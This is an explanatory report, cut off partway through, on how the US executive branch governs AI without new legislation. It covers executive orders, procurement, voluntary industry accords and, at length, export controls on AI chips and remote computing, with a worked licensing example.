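# How the US executive branch can govern AI without new legislation

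## What the executive can do without Congress

Most federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the executive branch: the President, the White House staff, and the departments and agencies. Members of Congress have proposed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. But *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, mentions mandatory testing before release only as proposed legislation. Administrations of both parties have instead used their existing powers.

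Congress itself granted most of the powers that the executive can use to govern AI without new legislation. They come from statutes on trade, war production, government purchasing and consumer protection that Congress passed with other problems in mind. If someone sues, the administration has to show that the statute it relied on covers what it did.

### Four sources of power

Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that a presidential directive has legal effect only if it rests on the President's constitutional powers under Article II or on power that Congress has delegated. The government can also shape AI by managing its own operations and purchases, and by persuading companies to sign agreements. These two methods require less authority over outsiders but also achieve less.

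Few directives rest on the Constitution alone. The American Constitution Society (2025), a legal advocacy group, gives pardons, recess appointments and direction of the military as examples. Of these, only the military power matters much for AI. On June 5, 2026, President Trump used National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 to direct the national security agencies to work with industry so that their staff could use the most advanced models. As commander-in-chief, he needs little from Congress for that besides funding. The same authority gives him little power over a company that sells a chatbot to the public.

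Duties for private companies nearly always come from a statute. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the Commerce Department can require licenses for exports. The Defense Production Act gives the President powers over industry for national defense, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets him restrict transactions with a foreign element during a declared emergency. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Congress wrote none of these laws for frontier models, so an agency has to fit AI into their terms. Under IEEPA, for example, the emergency must arise wholly or substantially abroad, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. This makes IEEPA harder to use for risks from a model that an American company trains in Texas.

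The government is also an employer, a computer user and a very large customer. A President can instruct agencies which AI systems to adopt and how to secure them, and a procurement statute lets him set policy for what they buy. This power is therefore partly statutory too, but courts generally accept contract conditions that have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing. The Institute for Law & AI expected AI safety conditions to pass that test. The Trump administration has used purchasing for a different end. In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July and held in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy, the White House recommended that agencies contract only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias." Developers can avoid such terms by giving up federal business.

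The executive can reach a voluntary agreement with a company without having any power over it. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it adds no regulatory requirement, so a signatory that skipped the outside audit would break its commitment without violating any new rule.

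It is less clear how voluntary such arrangements are in practice. In June 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to set up optional government testing of some models before release. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider this offer alongside the same administration's requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies presumably consider the government's other powers when deciding whether to accept such an offer.

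### The instruments and whom they bind

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to federal agencies. Under a procedure President Kennedy set in 1962, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) circulates a draft, interested agencies comment, and Justice Department lawyers check its legality before the President signs. Richards notes that a draft commonly goes through at least three rounds of comments. The public has no formal role in these rounds. Presidents have issued significant orders without following this procedure, and skipping it has no legal consequence. Richards finds no clear difference in substance between executive orders, proclamations and presidential memoranda.

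A House committee wrote in 1957 that executive orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly," and the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* presents this description as widely accepted. The closing section of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains the usual limits. Agencies must carry out the order within existing law and with money Congress has appropriated, and the order gives nobody a right to sue the government. The funding limit has practical effects. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for one in its 2027 budget.

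Other instruments come from agencies, and some of them reach private companies directly.

| Instrument | How it comes about | Whom it can bind | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order | The President signs it | Federal agencies; private parties only where a statute or the Constitution gives the power | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
| Regulation | An agency proposes a rule under a statute, takes public comments, then issues a final version | Anyone the statute covers | A January 2024 proposal to make cloud providers verify foreign customers (at the proposal stage) |
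| Interim final rule | An agency puts a rule into effect on publication and takes comments afterwards | Anyone the statute covers | October 2023 rule on exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips |
| Is-informed letter | The export control office notifies one company that it now needs a license | That company, for the stated transaction, at once | August 2022 letter to Nvidia on chips for China and Russia |
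| OMB memorandum | OMB tells agencies how to carry out presidential policy and existing law | Federal agencies; suppliers feel it through contract terms | Loosening of Biden-era rules on agencies' own use of AI, 2025 |
| Agreement | Officials and a company settle terms | Those who sign, and sometimes only morally | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 |

Regulations, interim final rules and letters differ mainly in how much warning they give a company. A full rulemaking gives competitors, researchers and the public time to object before the rule takes effect. For the October 2023 chip rule, officials waived the 30-day wait that normally follows a new rule, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The letter to Nvidia, dated August 26, 2022, imposed its license requirement immediately.

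### The main agencies

A few bodies do most of this work.

- The Department of Commerce handles trade and industry, and contains the next three bodies on this list.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items that also have military uses.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidance, among them a widely known framework for managing AI risk.
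- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office inside NIST, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers.
- The Department of Energy (DOE) owns most of the national laboratories, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) runs the nuclear weapons program. Trump put the Energy Secretary in charge of uniting the laboratories' supercomputers and data for AI research, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on this "Genesis Mission."
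- OMB, part of the President's own executive office, oversees the budget and directs agencies through its memoranda.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the military's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Under Executive Order 14409 its director decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models."

The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which has also used the name "Department of War" since September 2025. Both names appear in official documents.

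### Hardware, creation and dissemination

In its 2024 survey, the Institute for Law & AI compared existing powers with those needed for an ambitious, comprehensive regime. Under that regime, the government would track and license both the hardware used to make frontier models (mostly advanced chips) and the training of those models. It would also license their "proliferation", which covers any release or transfer of a model, whether by selling access or by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

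The Institute thought the executive could not build all of this alone, and wrote that a robust regime "would almost certainly require new legislation." It objected partly on principle, because it thought a licensing program for a transformative technology should not normally come from the executive without any input from Congress. It then reviewed eleven groups of powers that might achieve part of the goal, of which five looked most promising.

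| Power | Hardware | Creation | Dissemination | A main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act | Track, license | Track, license | License | Licensing by this route would be unprecedented |
| Export controls | License | License | License | Published software is generally exempt |
| IEEPA | Track, license | Track, license | License | Needs a foreign element; exempts "informational materials" |
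| Conditions on federal funding | Track, license | Track, license | License | Companies can refuse the money |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | None | Track, license | License | Works case by case, and Congress built it for consumer harm |

The table makes the executive look stronger than it is, because the entries are only possible uses and the Institute deliberately included powers that would probably face serious legal challenges. It did not estimate the odds in any lawsuit, saying that too much would depend on the details. Its judgments of how likely each use was also date from 2024, when a different President was in office.

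Together, these limits leave the executive with few powers over some developers. If a developer trains a model in the United States, sells it only to Americans and accepts no federal money, funding conditions do not apply to it, and IEEPA and the export rules mostly do not either. That leaves the Defense Production Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act. The Institute thought both could help the government gather information about such a developer, but considered an outright licensing scheme under either one unlikely.

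In practice, the executive has gone furthest on hardware, by requiring licenses for chip exports. The spread of models is the hardest part to control. Export rules generally exempt software that is already publicly available, so the Bureau of Industry and Security cannot normally use them to stop a developer from publishing a model. Removing the exemption would invite a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

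### From Executive Order 14110 to "Super Intelligence"

Four documents mark the main turns in policy since 2023.

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It mostly gave tasks to agencies, but it also led to a reporting duty for developers. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.
- July 23, 2025: The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a long list of recommended actions, many with a lead agency. NIST, for instance, was to revise its AI risk framework, and CAISI was to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.
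- June 2, 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary testing arrangement and ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.
- September 29, 2026: Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), that made "Super Intelligence" the official term for AI.

The Congressional Research Service sees a shift in emphasis from safety (such as aligning models with human values) in the Biden order to security (such as protecting systems from cyberattack) in the June 2026 order. It sees more continuity in method, as federal policy has kept relying on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with companies and agencies' existing authority.

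Trump's renaming order gave the name "Super Intelligence," or SI, to everything that federal law already defines as AI. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that this definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set for it. An ordinary spam filter would presumably qualify. The order is easy to misread because the AI industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

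Agencies must now call AI "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until November 28 (60 days) to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the statutory definition, which only Congress can change.

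Compliance has followed the limits of presidential authority fairly closely. By early December, Giella found, officials had mostly complied, though State Department and DOE pages still mixed the two terms. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence," and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would too. Official papers from late 2026 therefore contain both names. Compliance guidance on SI from the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force covers AI in the ordinary legal sense, and the statutes behind the guidance still use the older term.

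## How export control law works

Export control law lets the US government decide which goods, software and technical information may leave the country, who may receive them and for what purpose. For civilian and dual-use items, this power comes from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which President Trump signed in August 2018 as part of an annual defense authorization act. Its two most important provisions are sections 4812 and 4813 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited both in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a short rule from November. Section 4812 authorizes the regulation of exports. Section 4813 authorizes lists of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy, restrictions on exports to them, and any other action that is needed to carry out the statute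 and not otherwise prohibited by law.

Congress left nearly all the detail to the EAR, which BIS can rewrite. A company therefore has to rely far more on the regulations than on the statute to learn whether it needs a license (official permission for a particular transaction).

### What counts as an export

The definitions in Part 734 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, cover much more than goods crossing the US border.

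| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner | A Texas company ships servers to Malaysia |
| Reexport | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The Malaysian buyer ships the servers on to Indonesia |
| Transfer (in-country) | A change of end use or end user within one foreign country | The buyer sells the servers to another Malaysian firm |
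| Release | An inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of it with one | An engineer goes through chip designs with a foreign colleague |
| Deemed export | A release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | The same conversation takes place in California |

"Technology" means technical information, such as the know-how for making a chip, not the chip itself. A deemed export counts as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing a controlled design in California to an engineer from China who has become a Canadian citizen is legally an export to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, so an employer can share designs with them freely.

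The deemed-export definition covers source code, which programmers write and read, but expressly excludes object code, which computers run. A release also has to reveal something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Giving someone a password requires the same authorization as giving them the technology if the person sharing it knows that an unauthorized release will follow. Companies may store unclassified technology on foreign servers without this counting as an export if they encrypt it end to end to a set standard and do not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo.

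BIS wrote these definitions for machines, blueprints and code. They fit a shipment of servers much better than a chatbot's answer to a foreign user. This mismatch became an actual legal problem when Commerce sent its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

### From item to license

A hypothetical Texas company wants to sell 100 AI servers to a data center operator in Malaysia. Each server holds eight advanced chips made in Taiwan. Before the company ships anything, its compliance staff have to work through a series of questions.

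The first step is to determine whether an item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). With a few exclusions, the EAR cover everything in the United States and every US-origin item anywhere in the world. The main exclusions for AI are information and software published without restrictions on further sharing, and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Servers in a Texas warehouse are therefore subject to the EAR, even if their chips were made in Taiwan.

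Assembling the servers in Mexico and shipping them straight to Malaysia would probably not avoid US export controls. The Export Administration Regulations cover foreign-made goods if controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value, generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations. For some items, any amount is enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also rely on the foreign direct product rules, which cover goods made abroad with specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. Advanced chip plants generally depend on American tools, so a chip can fall under US law without ever entering the United States. The rule for advanced computing applies to shipments to any country, while others apply only to particular destinations, such as Russia, or to particular companies.

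If an item is subject to the EAR, the next step in determining whether the company needs a license is to classify the item. BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, which has more than 3,000 items, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the broad category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and servers built around them under 4A090. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is "EAR99" and usually doesn't need a license. An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS to classify the item.

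The staff then match the ECCN to the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and an item may need a license for one group but not another. Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, includes China. Malaysia is not in that group, but *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS interim final rule that took effect on November 19, added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. The requirement does not apply to buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if the exporter files certain reports. The Malaysian operator has neither, so this rule alone requires the Texas company to get a license.

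Exporters also have to check the buyer's name. The Entity List identifies foreign companies, organizations and people for whom exporters need a license, sometimes for every item subject to the EAR. To list a party under the standard that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) adopted when it widened the list, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party is involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The restrictions can cover even EAR99 goods, so BIS can block a firm from buying ordinary office computers without restricting sales to anyone else.

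A listed company can avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. BIS tried to close this gap on September 29, 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). BIS suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade deal with China, and has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. If a listed company owned 60 percent of the Malaysian operator, the operator would not count as listed today. The gap is smaller for AI chips than for other goods, because having a Chinese ultimate parent separately triggers a license requirement.

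Even when the buyer is not restricted, exporters need a license for almost any item if they know it will go toward nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or certain military and intelligence uses. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a company cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask. Related controls apply to Americans rather than goods. A US engineer may need a license to help a Chinese plant make certain advanced chips, even if she brings no controlled item.

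The November rule added an end use that could cover the Texas shipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide companies based in China, other D:5 countries or Macau with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of chip computing power. Suppose each chip in the shipment has a TPP of 16,000. Each server then provides 128,000 TPP, and all 100 servers provide 12.8 million. If the operator plans to rent all of them to a Chinese company, the total exceeds the threshold. If it plans to rent out only 90, the total is 11.52 million and this control does not apply, unless the operator is already supplying Chinese customers from the same site or a linked one.

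The exporter's last step is to look for a license exception, which BIS's *License Exceptions* (2023) describes as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise need a license. The exporter decides for itself whether it meets the conditions and bears the risk of being wrong. We assume that no exception fits the Malaysian sale.

The company must therefore apply to BIS. A 1995 presidential order also lets the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications, and in ECRA Congress expressed its view that licensing should follow that order. If the departments disagree, an interagency Operating Committee takes up the dispute, and for emerging or foundational technology it may decide by majority vote. The review policy that officials apply depends on why the license is required. They judge applications under the new data center control case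 by case, while the Entity List states the policy for each listed party.

Export license applications can take a long time. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports on an August survey by the US-China Business Council, whose members do business in China. Many members had experienced long delays, and 82 percent of those affected said a Chinese or other non-American supplier could already take the order. The survey shows why companies care about delay almost as much as refusal, but the figure is weak evidence about AI chips because the council has an interest in faster licensing and its members sell many kinds of goods.

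Export controls still apply after the licensed servers reach Malaysia. Shipping them to Indonesia is a reexport, and selling them to another company in Malaysia or putting them to a prohibited use there is an in-country transfer. Either may require a new license, and the operator, a foreign company outside the United States, is responsible for obtaining it. BIS can't act until it learns of the change, and detecting one is much harder than checking a shipment at a US port.

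### Emerging and foundational technologies

Control lists always lag somewhat behind technology. Section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code requires the President to run a continuing interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already covered by certain older controls. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State take part, and they may draw on public information, classified intelligence, reviews of foreign investments and advice from an expert committee. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether controls would hold back American development, and whether controls would slow the technology's spread. The process must include public notice and comment.

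Once the process has identified a technology, the Commerce Secretary must set appropriate controls. The Secretary has wide discretion over their level but must at least require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China is one of those countries. The Secretary may not use this provision to control the "informational materials" that IEEPA protects, and does not have to require a license where, for example, a company sells a finished product that it generally makes available to customers. The State Department must also propose the control to the international groups that coordinate export policy. If a group has not adopted it after three years, US officials may decide whether the United States should keep controlling the technology on its own.

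Section 4817 also allows "interim controls," such as a notice telling a particular person that an export needs a license. These let BIS act before it has written a rule, and Commerce cited the provision in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. But the Secretary's power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)," which sets up the interagency process and requires the comment period. A company that receives a letter about a technology nobody has formally identified can argue that the Secretary does not yet have this power. The government could answer that interim controls are meant for urgent cases, and that Congress did not prescribe any particular form for the identification. On the text alone, the company seems to have the better argument, because interim controls are a way of controlling technology that has already been identified.

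### The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most federal agencies to take public comments before issuing a rule and to explain the final rule. People harmed by a rule can then ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary or contrary to law.

BIS is largely free of these duties. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts functions exercised under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review. BIS relied on this section in November 2026 to extend the suspension of the Affiliates Rule without first asking for public comment. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 already exempted Commerce's actions from the judicial review provisions and was the only major export control statute of the time to do so.

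A practical argument for the exemption is that foreign buyers could stockpile chips if BIS announced a restriction a year ahead. But the exemption also covers decisions where surprise has no value, and it removes the stage at which outsiders would catch mistakes. Challengers also lose their most useful claim, that an agency ignored evidence or gave poor reasons. They can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or went beyond what ECRA allows, but those claims are generally harder to win.

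Some checks remain despite ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. Certain penalty proceedings keep their procedural protections. Before amending the EAR, the President must notify one committee in each house of Congress and explain the reasons for the change. The comment period in section 4817 still applies because ECRA itself requires it. The exemption also does not extend to the Freedom of Information Act, although ECRA restricts the disclosure of licensing information.

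### Proposed rules, interim final rules and letters

BIS can still choose to ask for comments first. In July 2024 it proposed wider controls on military and intelligence users in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), and gave the public until September 27 to respond. The instrument BIS chooses largely determines who learns of a new control and when.

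| | Proposed rule | Interim final rule | Is-informed letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Months or years; the 2008 change to the Entity List took over 14 months from proposal to effect | In effect on publication | In effect on notice |
| Publicity | Public text, with comments before it binds anyone | Public text, with comments afterwards | Confidential, unless someone releases it |
| Reach | Everyone the final rule covers | Everyone the rule covers | The company that receives it, for the stated transactions |

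An interim final rule can take effect quickly. BIS filed the November 2026 rule for public inspection on November 16, and it took effect three days later. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider commenting on the 12,000,000 threshold, which they must comply with in the meantime, and on how BIS adds up linked data centers.

An is-informed letter is faster still and needs no new regulation. The EAR already allow BIS to "inform" a person that a transaction requires a license, typically because of a risk that the item will reach a forbidden use or user. For foreign-made goods, only two named senior officials may give or direct this notice. They can give it orally if a signed letter follows within two working days. The requirement applies even if the company disputes the risk, and its competitors can keep selling the same product until they receive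 their own letters.

The difference matters for goods already in transit. The November rule had a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments en route. Several kinds of is-informed notice are stricter. According to GlobalSpec's *Control Policy* (2023), a reprint of section 744.1 of the EAR, an exporter who receives one while goods are in transit may not send them any further without a license. If BIS sent the Texas company such a notice while its servers were at a port in Japan, the servers could not leave the port without a license.

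Letters work best as a stopgap until BIS can publish a general rule. BIS sent its August 2022 letter to Nvidia about six weeks before it published chip controls that bound the whole industry and that anyone could read. If no rule follows a letter, one company has an obligation that its rivals do not share and that the public may not know about.

### Penalties and the capacity to enforce

Under ECRA, a willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. For civil violations, which do not require proof of intent, BIS can impose a fine of up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A single AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the maximum civil fine for a large order would be twice the order's value. BIS can also revoke a company's licenses or bar it from exporting,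 which might be worse for a chip company than any fine.

Actual penalties are rising, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* from CSIS, a Washington research organization, and a pending bill could raise the maximum fines. CSIS adds that government training and outreach for exporters have slowed. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, similarly describes a Commerce Department that emphasizes enforcement and engages less with industry. Stricter enforcement with less guidance fits poorly with rules that depend heavily on companies to classify their own goods and investigate their own customers.

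BIS is small for an agency that writes rules, processes licenses and investigates violations around the world. In fiscal year 2024, it had a budget of about $191 million and a staff in the hundreds. Proposed cuts have since drawn criticism from both parties, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Management may also be a constraint. In November 2026, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported that former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Secretary Howard Lutnick, and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

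BIS does not always control its own rules. When it announced the November chip rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it explained that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had ordered and written the rule. BIS still has to process the resulting license applications.

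## Export controls on chips and remote computing

Most BIS actions on AI concern chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and each has to be physically shipped, which makes chips easier to regulate than files.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2024

On October 7, 2022, BIS issued an interim final rule on advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. Exporting a chip to China required a license if the chip exceeded a set level of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but kept the processing power of its best chips. Chinese companies bought them legally for about a year.

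The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in October 2023 with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It dropped the link-speed test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. (Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but the rule does not count that.) Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license, as did some less powerful ones. The rule also covered sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

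Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400 was just low enough to avoid the new rule. BIS stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 with a letter to the company.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Chinese buyers could also get restricted chips through third countries. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025) cites press reports from July 2024 of an "underground network" that included sellers in Singapore. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement depending on the country.

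| Group | Examples | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 close partners | Japan, Germany, United Kingdom | Companies based there could generally buy without a license |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Singapore | Licenses up to a national limit of about 790 million TPP through 2027 (some 50,000 H100s), with more for approved data center operators |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia | Officials would presume that they should refuse a license |

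Small orders were mostly exempt from licensing. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, under the exemption.

The rule also created ECCN 4E091, the first entry on the control list for the weights of AI models. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless their weights had been published. A company would have needed a license to copy the covered weights to a server in most countries. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best model with published weights, because controlling them would have achieved little.

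Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without reducing any threat, since it covered technology already common in consumer computers. The European Commission objected that the rule split the European Union by counting only ten of its 27 member states as close partners. Defenders could answer that the exemption for small orders covered most buyers, and that Chinese suppliers could not replace Nvidia abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. His estimate supports the defenders for the short term, but it is weak evidence about whether customers would choose a Chinese supplier in 2028 because they no longer trusted American licensing.

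### Eighteen months without enforcement

The Trump administration sided with the critics. The rule had taken effect on January 13, 2025, but Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that companies generally did not have to comply until May 15. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

In 2025, BIS issued a press release and instructions to its enforcement staff on the AI Diffusion Rule, but no regulation repealing it. BIS and many other accounts called this a rescission, but the rule's text, including ECCN 4E091, stayed in the EAR until BIS formally removed most of it on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept a license exception for companies that make or store chips and the worldwide reach of the rule on chips made abroad with American technology.

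The delay apparently led some exporters to conclude that the older license requirement for companies headquartered in China was also suspended, since it sits in the same part of the EAR as the worldwide requirement that BIS had stopped enforcing. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026), said that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses, "very likely at scale."

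On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance to correct this reading. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule never affected it. Nvidia told reporters that nothing had changed for it. According to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a company official said a Commerce Department letter already required Nvidia to get a license for such shipments.

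McGuire and Nvidia could both be right, because the letter bound only Nvidia, while server makers and resellers also export its chips. Neither gave a number, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the year before the guidance. Data centers that had already received the chips could keep using them.

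### Selling chips to China for a share of the revenue

The executive can loosen export controls with as little procedure as it needs to tighten them. In July 2025 the administration reversed its position on the H20. In August, Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, would get licenses for certain sales to China and pay the government 15 percent of the revenue. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation to put this into effect.

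Trump went further on December 8, 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the United States. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would judge license applications for such sales case by case, rather than presume that they should refuse them.

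The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X, which BIS named in its announcement, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. BIS seems to have set the limits to include chips that the companies already wanted to sell. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, well above the limit.

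Exporters must also have an independent laboratory in the United States test a sample of each batch, according to the law firm Pillsbury. They may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as they have shipped to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen for unauthorized remote users, and the exporter must certify that the sales will not cause a shortage in the United States. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, argued in a January 2026 letter that the scarcity of memory chips should therefore limit the number of licenses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

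The arrangement that gives the government 15 percent of the revenue from chip sales to China looks unlawful under the text of the Export Control Reform Act. The act bars any fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. The government could argue that a percentage of later sales is not a processing fee, and that the companies agreed to pay it. But if officials will grant a license only to a company that promises to pay, the payment is closely connected with their consideration of the application. The Constitution also forbids taxes on articles exported from any state, although an argument based on that ban is weaker for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China.

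For the H200, the administration found a legally safer way to collect its 25 percent. The testing condition brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States before they go to China. On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. The government can therefore collect the money as an import duty, which ECRA does not prohibit. A challenger could still argue that the duty is really a license fee, and that chips that enter only for a laboratory test pose little threat to national security.

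A court may never decide either question. Nvidia and AMD want to sell the chips to China, so they have little reason to sue. A member of the public who opposes the sales would struggle to show the personal injury that federal courts require.

### The November 2026 rule

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still rent them. It could, for example, pay a data center in Malaysia to train its model, then download the weights. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to January 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that cloud computing was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

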